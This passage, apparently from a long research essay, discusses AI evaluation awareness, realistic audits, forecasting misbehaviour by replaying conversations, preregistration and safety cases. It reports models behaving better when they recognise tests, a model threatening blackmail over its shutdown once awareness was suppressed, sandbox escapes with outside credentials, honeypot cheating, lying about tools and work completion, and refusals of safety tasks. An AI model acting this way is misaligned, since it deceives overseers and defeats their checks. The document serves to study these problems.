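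The simplest measure of awareness is how often a model mentions being tested. By this measure, Anthropic reports significantly more awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. But the rate can change for reasons largely unrelated to awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model made such comments about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

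A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported a measure closer to what an evaluator needs. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal activity connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. As cheema reports, 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and the 29% for Mythos Preview do not show a trend, because the 29% also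 includes cases in which awareness changed nothing.

That 43% of the audit could still be useful evidence, because the model might have refused a request, added a warning or left a trap alone even without suspecting a test. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results. cheema also finds the card unclear about how common awareness is. A score between 2 and 5 can mean either that the evidence of awareness is weak or that the model recognised the test but did not act on it, so the share of transcripts with any awareness could be well above 43%.

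Another Anthropic test suggests that awareness doesn't fully explain good results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 also suspects more often that it is being tested, so it could have behaved better partly for that reason. But Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in only 3.3% of scenarios, although its awareness score was almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. The awareness scores and the sandbox results come from different scenarios, so this comparison is only suggestive.

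### Experiments that measure the effect

One way to measure the effect of awareness is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a test on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. In a honeypot task that gave the model an opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%.

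peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one added line in one task. The line may also have worked as an instruction, since a model told that somebody is measuring its behaviour might infer that cheating is unwelcome. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in many of the runs without the line. In that case the 34% is already too low, and the experiment understates the effect.

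On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But some of Fable 5.2's replies misdescribed its own solutions, and it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a honeypot. These results are consistent with a model that has learned to avoid recognisable traps, though a single programming task can't establish that Fable 5.2 has done so.

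In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The training reduced the covert action rate of OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers found that being aware of a test made the model less likely to act covertly, and being unaware made it more likely. They could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

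In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, one of the researchers says they filtered out training examples in which the model showed awareness of being tested, but its awareness still rose during a very small training run. He expects the same to happen by default to anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news report, describes a study Anthropic published in July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned the executive planning to shut it down was having an affair. It never blackmailed the executive, but the concepts "fake" and "fictional" became active inside the model before it replied. When the researchers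 suppressed these concepts, the model threatened in some runs to reveal the affair.

This is good evidence that the model's perfect record depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged. It also fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail in artificial scenarios but did worse far from its training. However, suppressing a concept may disrupt the model's judgement as well as remove its awareness, as when altered models in *AuditBench* confessed to faults they did not have. A useful control would be to suppress unrelated concepts equally strongly. If that led to just as much blackmail, awareness would not be the explanation.

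A model that knows it is being tested does not always behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there will be no real consequences, in which case the test makes the model look worse than it is. The researchers found internal activity associated with awareness of being tested in several open-weight models and steered the models towards or away from it. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, another account of the work, reports that the effect on safety behaviour was significant and differed between models. An evaluator therefore can't correct every model's score by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

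### More realistic tests

The indistinguishability argument depends on models having a cue that they are being tested, which they lack if they can't tell tests from real use. According to Business Standard, Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure.

In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. AISI built software on top of Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool, to imitate the environment of a real coding agent. The models considered whether they were being tested much less often in this environment than in Petri itself.

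AISI then examined separately whether models could recognise a test from its simulated environment and from its tasks. It summarised tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran them in the simulated environment, and asked models to distinguish the results from records of the real work. The models could not do so reliably, so they were no longer recognising tests from the environment. But when prompted, they could still distinguish the alignment tests from harmless real work, because the tasks looked like tests.

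None of the three models sabotaged the research, though Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with certain safety tasks. AISI calls the result encouraging but notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The result is also weaker because the models could recognise the tasks as tests when asked, although they may not have done so while working.

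A failed booking need not make the errand company's test look unusual, because booking pages also fail in ordinary use. A test of whether a model would sabotage safety research is harder to disguise. It has to give the model a chance to sabotage the research, which most real work doesn't, so the opportunity itself is a cue that the model is being tested.

Ivanov says he has made tests that models could not distinguish from production data. He adds that it would be fine for models to always suspect a test, as long as they suspected it equally in real use. This agrees with Santos-Grueiro's formula, in which only the difference between the two settings matters. If the assistant treated every customer as a possible auditor, the company could use its audit results.

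Another proposal is to keep models from learning about tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that laboratories remove information about specific evaluations, training environments and oversight methods from the training text of potentially dangerous models. Some models already reason about their training, and Cam cites Apollo's report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, spontaneously considered how training on its actions could change its later behaviour. Cam admits that the case for filtering rests heavily on intuition and wants experiments first. Filtering also would not hide cues in the test itself, such as restaurants without reviews.

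To check whether its audit is realistic, the errand company could train a copy of the assistant to tell audit errands from real ones. If the copy succeeded on new examples, the errands would contain a usable cue and the claim of realism would fail. If it did no better than chance, the released assistant probably couldn't tell them apart either, but a cue could still exist. In practice, the company could not show that the copy was right no more than 50.005% of the time, because even a standard error of 0.005 percentage points would require about 100 million comparisons. For a limit as strict as 1 in 10,000, the company also needs evidence that the assistant does not act on whatever it notices.

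A difference in behaviour would also be evidence that an audit is unrealistic. Suppose the assistant made false reports after 0.5% of failed bookings in the audit and after 3% of similar failures with customers. The company would know that its audit was misleading even if nobody could find the cue.

### Measuring awareness inside the model

Internal measurements could provide some of that missing evidence. If the company suppressed the assistant's awareness of being tested and its rate of false reports stayed the same, that would support the claim that its good behaviour does not depend on recognising tests. A large increase in false reports would count against the claim, unless suppressing unrelated concepts had the same effect.

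Both results depend on the method finding all of the assistant's awareness that it is being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. The company can check the method by planting awareness, just as it plants flaws to find an audit's detection rate. It could train some copies of the assistant to admit failures only when a certain cue appears, then see whether the method detects the switch. A low reading for the released assistant would be weak evidence if the method missed most of the planted switches, or if the assistant could still pick out audit errands when asked after its awareness had been suppressed.

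High readings also need a check. If the method often indicated test awareness in conversations with real customers, either the assistant suspected a test there too or the readings were false alarms. To interpret a figure such as 43%, readers need to know how often the method indicates awareness outside tests.

An outside auditor without access to the model's internal activity can still vary what the prompt says about testing, as peralice did. Reporting the rate of misbehaviour with and without a line about testing would take little extra work and would answer part of cheema's criticism.

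### Evidence that does not depend on the model being unaware

A developer can also rely on evidence that would hold up even if the model recognised every test. Anthropic says it intends to keep parallel lines of argument. For the 5.2 models, Help Net Security lists monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

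These sources of evidence differ in how much they depend on the model not knowing that it is being tested or monitored. A model can recognise external tests too, as Muse Spark showed when it named its testers. Transcripts of real work are better because the tasks and consequences are real, but a model may know that the company reads them. Anthropic says its models may understand their monitoring better than the company believes, in which case they might also find gaps in it. Evidence about how training works, such as experiments that deliberately try to produce hidden misbehaviour, does not depend on the released model being unaware, but someone has to show that the experiments resemble that model's training.

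METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. METR's main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned aims as "Uncertain".

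Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 distinguishes misalignment throughout a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the second kind may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. When Mythos 5.2 arrived, the company accepted that the model's greater capabilities weakened two of the claims supporting its conclusions, one of which relies on the alignment assessment. It kept the conclusions because, as Zvi reports, it considered them overdetermined, meaning that the remaining arguments were enough.

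One way to test that defence is to remove all the evidence that depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use, then check whether the rest still supports the conclusion. If it doesn't, the conclusion was not overdetermined. A single case of serious misbehaviour that escaped the monitoring, the transcript reviews and the internal measurements would also count against the defence, because it would show that these checks can fail together.

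For the errand assistant, some of the strongest evidence of this kind is fairly simple. The separate program that checks for confirmation numbers works whether or not the assistant suspects a test. The count of false reports after release is also still useful, because it records real failures with real customers. If the rate stays well below 1 in 10,000, it matters little whether the assistant thought it was being watched, as long as it would think so just as often next month. A developer worried about a single catastrophic act cannot wait for such a count, and has to rely more on evidence about training and on restrictions that hold even if the model tries to get around them.

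## Forecasting behaviour before release and judging the forecast afterwards

Counting false reports after release will show whether the errand company's claim was true, but the company has to decide whether to release the system before anyone can count them. It can, however, forecast the count. If it publishes the forecast before release and the outcome afterwards, readers learn how accurate its forecasts are, which helps them judge the next one.

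OpenAI has tried forecasting the behaviour of its own chat models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a method they call deployment simulation. They had new models continue old conversations and used the replies to predict how often each model would misbehave with real users. They mainly tested the method on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, but also applied it to earlier GPT-5 models, whose behaviour they already knew.

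### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions and count. The share of replies that show a certain misbehaviour is the forecast for it.
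5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and publish how well the forecasts did.

The errand company could take 200,000 requests that customers made to its current assistant and have the new assistant write the next reply to each. Failed bookings would appear in the sample about as often as they do in the app, so the company would no longer have to guess how often tasks fail in ordinary use. The sample would also include confusing requests that no test writer would think of.

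The method simulates only one reply per conversation, although a user might have written something different if the new assistant had handled the earlier messages. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding sessions, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

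A grader based on GPT-5 checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, including "misrepresenting work completion", in which the model claims to have done a task or answered a question when it has not. The errand company has promised to keep a similar behaviour below 1 reply in 10,000.

Replayed conversations also give a model few signs that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In traditional alignment tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. On both measures, and on a third that counted reasoning about oversight, the rates for replayed conversations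 were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

### What OpenAI registered in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the data. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than a guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
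- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

Guessing that nothing will change takes no work, so a forecasting method that is no more accurate has not yet proved worth the effort. The second baseline used prompts chosen for their difficulty. Models fail far more often on these than in ordinary use, so the researchers had to convert one rate into the other. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates for three earlier models and read off a value for GPT-5.4. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast, so this baseline was easier to beat than a better traditional method might have been.

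The limit of 3 in 100,000 depends on how many times a behaviour must occur for the audit to find it. The researchers assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real replies. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 in 100,000 would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new behaviours raises the chance of missing at least one to 5%. The rule of three would give a lower limit, but only for an audit that can detect a behaviour from a single case.

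To compare forecasts, they used a standard score for predicted probabilities:

L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies checked and K is the number that showed the misbehaviour. A lower score is better. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the rate she believes. Confident mistakes score very badly, such as a forecast of almost zero when the misbehaviour then turns up regularly.

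This score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. Extremist replies were so rare that a forecast three and a half times too low hardly affected the total. This weighting may be wrong for a safety claim, because some of the rarest categories are also the most harmful. The researchers therefore also report how many times too high or too low each forecast was.

### How the forecasts did

The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column compares the forecast's score with that of the no-change guess, multiplied by 100,000. A negative number means the forecast did better.

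| Category | GPT-5.2's rate (the no-change guess) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | +0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
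| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |

The best result is for lying about tools, in which the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. A guess that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been about 65 cases per 100,000 replies. The forecast was three times as high and almost exactly right, so it was a risky prediction that came true. The forecast for misrepresenting work completion was also accurate, but it deserves much less credit because the no-change guess was even closer.

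The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the no-change guess was too low by a factor of only about three.

Over all 20 categories, the forecasts did not beat the guess of no change. They scored better in 11 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the forecasts would occur 66% of the time. Even without calculator hacking, the average would have barely favoured the no-change guess.

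The forecasts scored better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs, 24 give an average at least as favourable to the forecasts as the real one, so p = 0.047. With so few categories, the result depends heavily on two of them, sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

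The history of the registration weakens this result further. The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March. After release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They first looked at the outcomes the next day. They then found and corrected a coding error in the estimates from Challenging Prompts and a wrongly copied rate for GPT-5.2.

| Version of the forecasts | p against no change | p against Challenging Prompts |
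|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first version was a forecast in the ordinary sense, and it did not pass the usual threshold of 0.05 against either rival. Williams and colleagues describe the April forecasts as blind to the outcomes and say that nobody should treat the final 0.047 as confirming their hypothesis. By April, GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks, and people at OpenAI could have picked up an impression of its faults without opening the data. (The dates in the paper do not quite agree. Its measurements began on 12 March, supposedly seven days after release, which would put the release a day before the first registration. This hardly matters, because the outcomes did not exist yet on either date.)

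The direction of change was easier to forecast than the rate. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. In the 13 cases where Challenging Prompts could also be compared, the method was right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so the test gave no direction. Most of these cases come from the retrospective analyses, so they are weaker evidence than the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

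For GPT-5.4, the forecasts came closer than the no-change guess in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This doesn't make up for the disappointing overall result, because nobody knew beforehand which categories would change, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the no-change guess was wrong in every one. Even with that advantage, the result could be chance, since a method no better than its rival would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time.

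The third hypothesis fared better, as the audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. This supports the hypothesis only if the audit finds every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs ten times or more, and there is little evidence that it does. In a retrospective test on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the audit would have found calculator hacking, which was new at the time. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Planting a few unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour among the replies would give a better estimate of the audit's detection rate.

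OpenAI trained the models, chose the categories, wrote the grader's instructions and held the conversation data. Outsiders can compare the published results with the registered forecasts, but they can't count the outcomes themselves. An accurate forecast also doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If the grader missed half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast and the measured outcome would both be half the true rate and would still match.

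An accurate forecast can be a reason not to release a model, as with forecasts for the worst queries. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) describe a program that always sends complaints to the wrong department, which makes it perfectly predictable but useless. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would misrepresent work completion was nearly right, but the actual rate of 26 in 10,000 would be 26 times the errand company's limit, although OpenAI's category is broader than false reports of finished work.

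The errand company needs a margin for error. Most of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. To support its limit of 100 false reports per million replies, the company would need a forecast below 20 to allow for a fivefold underestimate, or below 5 to allow for another 21-fold miss.

### Forecasting from public conversations

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they could use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new last reply for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with real rates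 in 19 categories.

Forecasts based on the old WildChat conversations were more accurate than one might expect, with 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the main study, which used three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when tested with WildChat, at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original conversations did not have this fault.

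Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times larger in six categories that they link to agents than in the other categories. This figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they give for eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so they probably calculated the two averages differently. It is still believable that the forecasts were worse for the six categories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and some were just greetings.

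Misrepresenting work completion is one of the six, so WildChat would be least reliable for an outside checker trying to forecast the errand assistant's false reports. A public collection of long sessions with tools would be more useful, provided a developer had checked it against private data.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

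Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. They do not know whether WildChat detects serious misalignment or whether Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

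### Deciding what a failed forecast refutes

A forecast always depends on assumptions as well as the claim being tested. To predict GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, the researchers had to assume that users would keep making similar requests, that the simulated browser worked like the real one, and that the grader was equally accurate before and after release. The forecast failed, so at least one assumption must have been false, but the failure did not show which.

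When a forecast fails, a developer can always protect the safety claim by blaming another assumption behind the forecast. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces it to the impossibility of testing hypotheses in isolation. The developer may be right, as astronomers were when they attributed the strange orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet.

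In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) agreed with Popper that a change made to rescue a theory is acceptable only if it also predicts something new. He called a series of such changes progressive if some of the new predictions came true, and degenerating if the changes only explained away failures.

Suppose the errand company forecasts 60 false reports per million replies, counts 180, and explains that Christmas is an unusual time. If it stops there, or quietly changes its claim to exclude December, it has made an ad hoc rescue, which only removes the conflict and weakens the claim. But the explanation might imply that the extra false reports came mostly from restaurants with special holiday menus, and that the rate would fall below 70 in January. The company would be taking a risk by making these predictions, because both could turn out to be wrong.

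Lakatos went further and held that no experiment alone refutes a theory, because scientists should keep the old theory until a better one replaces it. That is a poor rule for safety claims. The company promised to withdraw its claim at 130 false reports, so it should withdraw it at 180 whether or not it can explain them, though the explanation matters for its next forecast.

### Explaining the 21-fold miss

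Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to differences between the simulated and the real environment. The main alternative is that GPT-5.4's users made different requests than GPT-5.2's users did. To separate the two causes, the researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.4 regenerate the replies in the simulation. This replay should have produced roughly the real rate if changed conversations had caused the miss, whereas the rate should still have been wrong if the environment was the cause.

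The forecast was still wrong, and in the categories with the largest misses, most of the error came from simulating the environment imperfectly. The researchers calculate that with a perfect simulation, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error is the simulation error multiplied by this remaining error, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8 for calculator hacking.

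This is a good check because it could easily have pointed to the conversations. But "environment" here covers every difference between the simulation and the product apart from the conversations, so the comparison narrows the search without identifying a particular fault. The researchers suspect the cause was that the simulation's sampling pipeline, the software that generates the replies, differed from the real product's. They say they have since fixed this.

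The researchers' explanation also has to fit the earlier success with calculator hacking. The simulation reproduced that behaviour in GPT-5.1 well enough for the audit to find it, and the WildChat test gave a rate similar to the real one. Either something about the simulation must have changed between the two models, or GPT-5.4's behaviour must have depended on a detail of the browser that did not matter for GPT-5.1. The researchers do not say which.

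The explanation leads to a new prediction, as Lakatos's standard requires. If the pipeline was at fault, forecasts from the repaired pipeline should rarely be wrong by more than a factor of 2.5, including for calculator hacking. A forecast for a later model could test this. Until someone reports the result of such a test, the explanation is plausible and partly tested. The miss should still count fully against the published method's reliability, because a company using it in March would have been misled.

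The environment is even harder to simulate when a model acts as an agent. If the new errand assistant opens a different restaurant's page than the old one did, the old conversation doesn't show what that page would have displayed. Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, using a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

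The researchers then showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. With no help for the tool simulator, the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. However, the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they might overlook the same mistakes. Simulated replies can also look real and still misrepresent how often a model misbehaves, so comparing the forecast rates with the real ones is a better test. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but no outcomes to compare them with.

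### When the test itself is not isolated

Developers also use simulated tools because an unreleased model acting on live systems might leak private data or damage something during the evaluation, causing the harm the evaluation is meant to predict. They test dangerous behaviour in closed environments and assume that nothing the model does there can affect anyone outside.

Several times in 2026, agents in tests that were supposed to be isolated reached real systems. These incidents refuted the claim that the tests could not harm outsiders, regardless of why the agents behaved as they did.

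It can be unclear what an incident shows about a model's tendencies. Suppose an agent breaks into a server during a security exercise, and the server turns out to belong to a real business. The claim "this model will not attack real systems" seems to have failed, but the developer replies that the model mistook the server for part of the exercise. If so, the model should stop when it has clear evidence that a server is real. The developer can test this by giving the model such evidence in a properly isolated copy of the server. If the model continues the attack, the result contradicts the developer's explanation.

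A developer can also test the isolation before relying on it by asking people who did not build the environment to try to reach a harmless server outside. It could also record all outgoing traffic during the evaluation. If the testers fail to get out, that is only weak evidence that the isolation works if the model is better at getting out than they are. Even read-only access needs checking, because a request for a web page can carry private information in the page's address.

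The company that runs errands has the same problem on a small scale. If its test restaurants share a booking system with real ones, a test could fill a real restaurant with fake bookings. The company should list the isolation of its tests from real systems as an auxiliary assumption, alongside the grader's detection rate, and say how it checked that isolation.

### Does preregistration make a test more severe?

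The usual argument for registering a forecast is that it exposes selective reporting, because a registered plan lists the tests that a researcher might otherwise leave out.

Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, defends registration on these grounds but does not think every good test needs it. Data that suggested a hypothesis can sometimes test it severely, as with the average of a class's exam scores. She also describes identifying the kind of car that hit her 1976 Camaro by finding a tail fin that matched the dent. Similarly, if the errand company discovers that all its false reports follow the same broken confirmation page, it may have found the cause even though it never predicted one. It can repair the page and see whether the false reports stop.

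The first of Rubin's two objections in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* (2025) is that registration has no role in Popper's idea of severity. Popper measured severity by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than on background knowledge alone. That ratio is the same whether the researcher wrote the hypothesis down in advance or thought of it later, and whether or not she hid other tests. Popper did not think bias in individual scientists mattered much, because their rivals would criticise their work and try to refute it.

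This may be right about Popper, but it doesn't much help someone reading a system card. Rival scientists can correct a biased researcher if they can repeat the experiment, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the count of how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in private conversations. When critics can't redo the test, a record of the developer's plan is one of the few things they can examine.

Rubin's second objection is aimed at Mayo's kind of severity, which depends on how often a procedure would go wrong if it were repeated many times. Most researchers think they may change a registered plan for good reasons. Rubin cites surveys from five fields in which about three quarters of registered studies departed from their plans. A researcher who will switch to another analysis whenever the data look unsuitable is using a procedure with several possible analyses. Nobody can list all the switches she might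 have made with other data, so nobody can calculate how often the procedure would go wrong. Rubin concludes that such a study is no easier to evaluate than an unregistered one.

Lakens's *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that departing from a plan can make a test more severe or less severe, and that readers can judge the effect if the researcher reports the departure. For example, correcting a mistake in the plan may make a study more reliable. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, agrees that preregistration keeps its value when researchers document their changes, but notes that psychologists report most departures haphazardly or not at all.

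OpenAI's study supports both sides. Rubin is right that its p-value of 0.047 no longer has its textbook meaning, and Williams and colleagues accept this. But both late corrections made it harder for their own method to do well, because one strengthened the estimates from Challenging Prompts and the other improved the no-change guess for fabricated facts. Readers can see this because the earlier versions are on record, and they can also see that the forecasts made before release gave a p-value of 0.13. Without the registration, OpenAI could have published 0.047 alone. The registered study is therefore easier to evaluate than an unregistered one would have been, even if nobody can calculate its exact error rate.

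Mayo quotes a definition of preregistration by Daniël Lakens and colleagues, who require a plan "demonstrably created without access to the data". The March forecasts meet this standard if the outcomes did not exist yet. The April forecasts are harder to classify, because OpenAI already had the conversations and readers have to trust the team's statement that nobody had looked at them. An outside body could have held the grader's results until the new forecasts were registered.

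Rubin accepts that registration works well for fixed procedures such as factory quality control, where people understand the test and the consequences of each kind of mistake. The errand company's count is similar, because the company has already fixed the procedure and has little reason to change it once the count starts. In an open-ended audit, the auditor can register in advance how they will report the findings, but not what they will examine.

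Rubin also warns that a registered plan can make people reluctant to abandon a bad method. If the company learns in the second week that its grader cannot read Portuguese, it should fix the grader. *Multi-Stage Registration* suggests documenting when and why the plan changed during the study. The company could then report the count with both graders, so readers can see how much the change affected the result.

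The company could register a forecast range, such as 40 to 90 false reports per million replies, along with the old assistant's rate as a rival forecast and a list of the assumptions that might fail. It should also promise to replay the new assistant's own conversations afterwards, since that comparison was the most useful part of OpenAI's explanation. Registering every forecast would also let outsiders notice unpublished outcomes over several releases. For example, if the company registered ten forecasts and published only six outcomes, anyone could ask about the other four.

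## Combining the evidence and deciding what it permits

Shortly before release, the errand company has a fresh audit with no false reports, 30,000 clean replies to trial customers, a registered forecast and a separate program that checks confirmation numbers. The audit covers only 200 errands, the clean replies went to a small group of customers, and the forecast could easily be several times too low. The company needs to explain how this evidence fits together and whether it is enough. A safety case sets out that reasoning so that others can criticise it.

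### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and divided safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as the company's statement that there is at most 1 false report in 10,000 replies. Evidence is a result or record, such as the clean audit. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here the argument has to extend the result from 200 errands to millions of replies, and it needs premises such as "1 reply in 200 follows a failed task".

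A weak premise is easy to overlook when the logic is sound. In one form of argument that Lee and colleagues describe, a developer says that its system follows its safety framework, that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk, and that the system is therefore acceptable. The logic is valid, but the developer may have hundreds of pages of evidence for the first premise and almost none for the second. In another of their examples, a developer considers its new language model safe because it does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. That reasoning works only if ChatGPT and Gemini are safe enough for the same use. Lee and colleagues found that safety cases often compare a system with a baseline but give no account of how well anyone has checked the baseline.

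*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments by what keeps the system from causing a catastrophe, and its four categories also fit smaller harms. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. For example, a program that can only sort messages into folders could not write a false report. A control argument relies on outside restrictions, such as the program that holds back any booking report without a confirmation number. A trustworthiness argument is that the assistant could make false reports but reliably doesn't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of another AI system that has earned people's trust. If the assistant turned out to have behaved well just because it recognised the tests, only the inability and control arguments would still hold.

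### What each kind of evidence puts at risk

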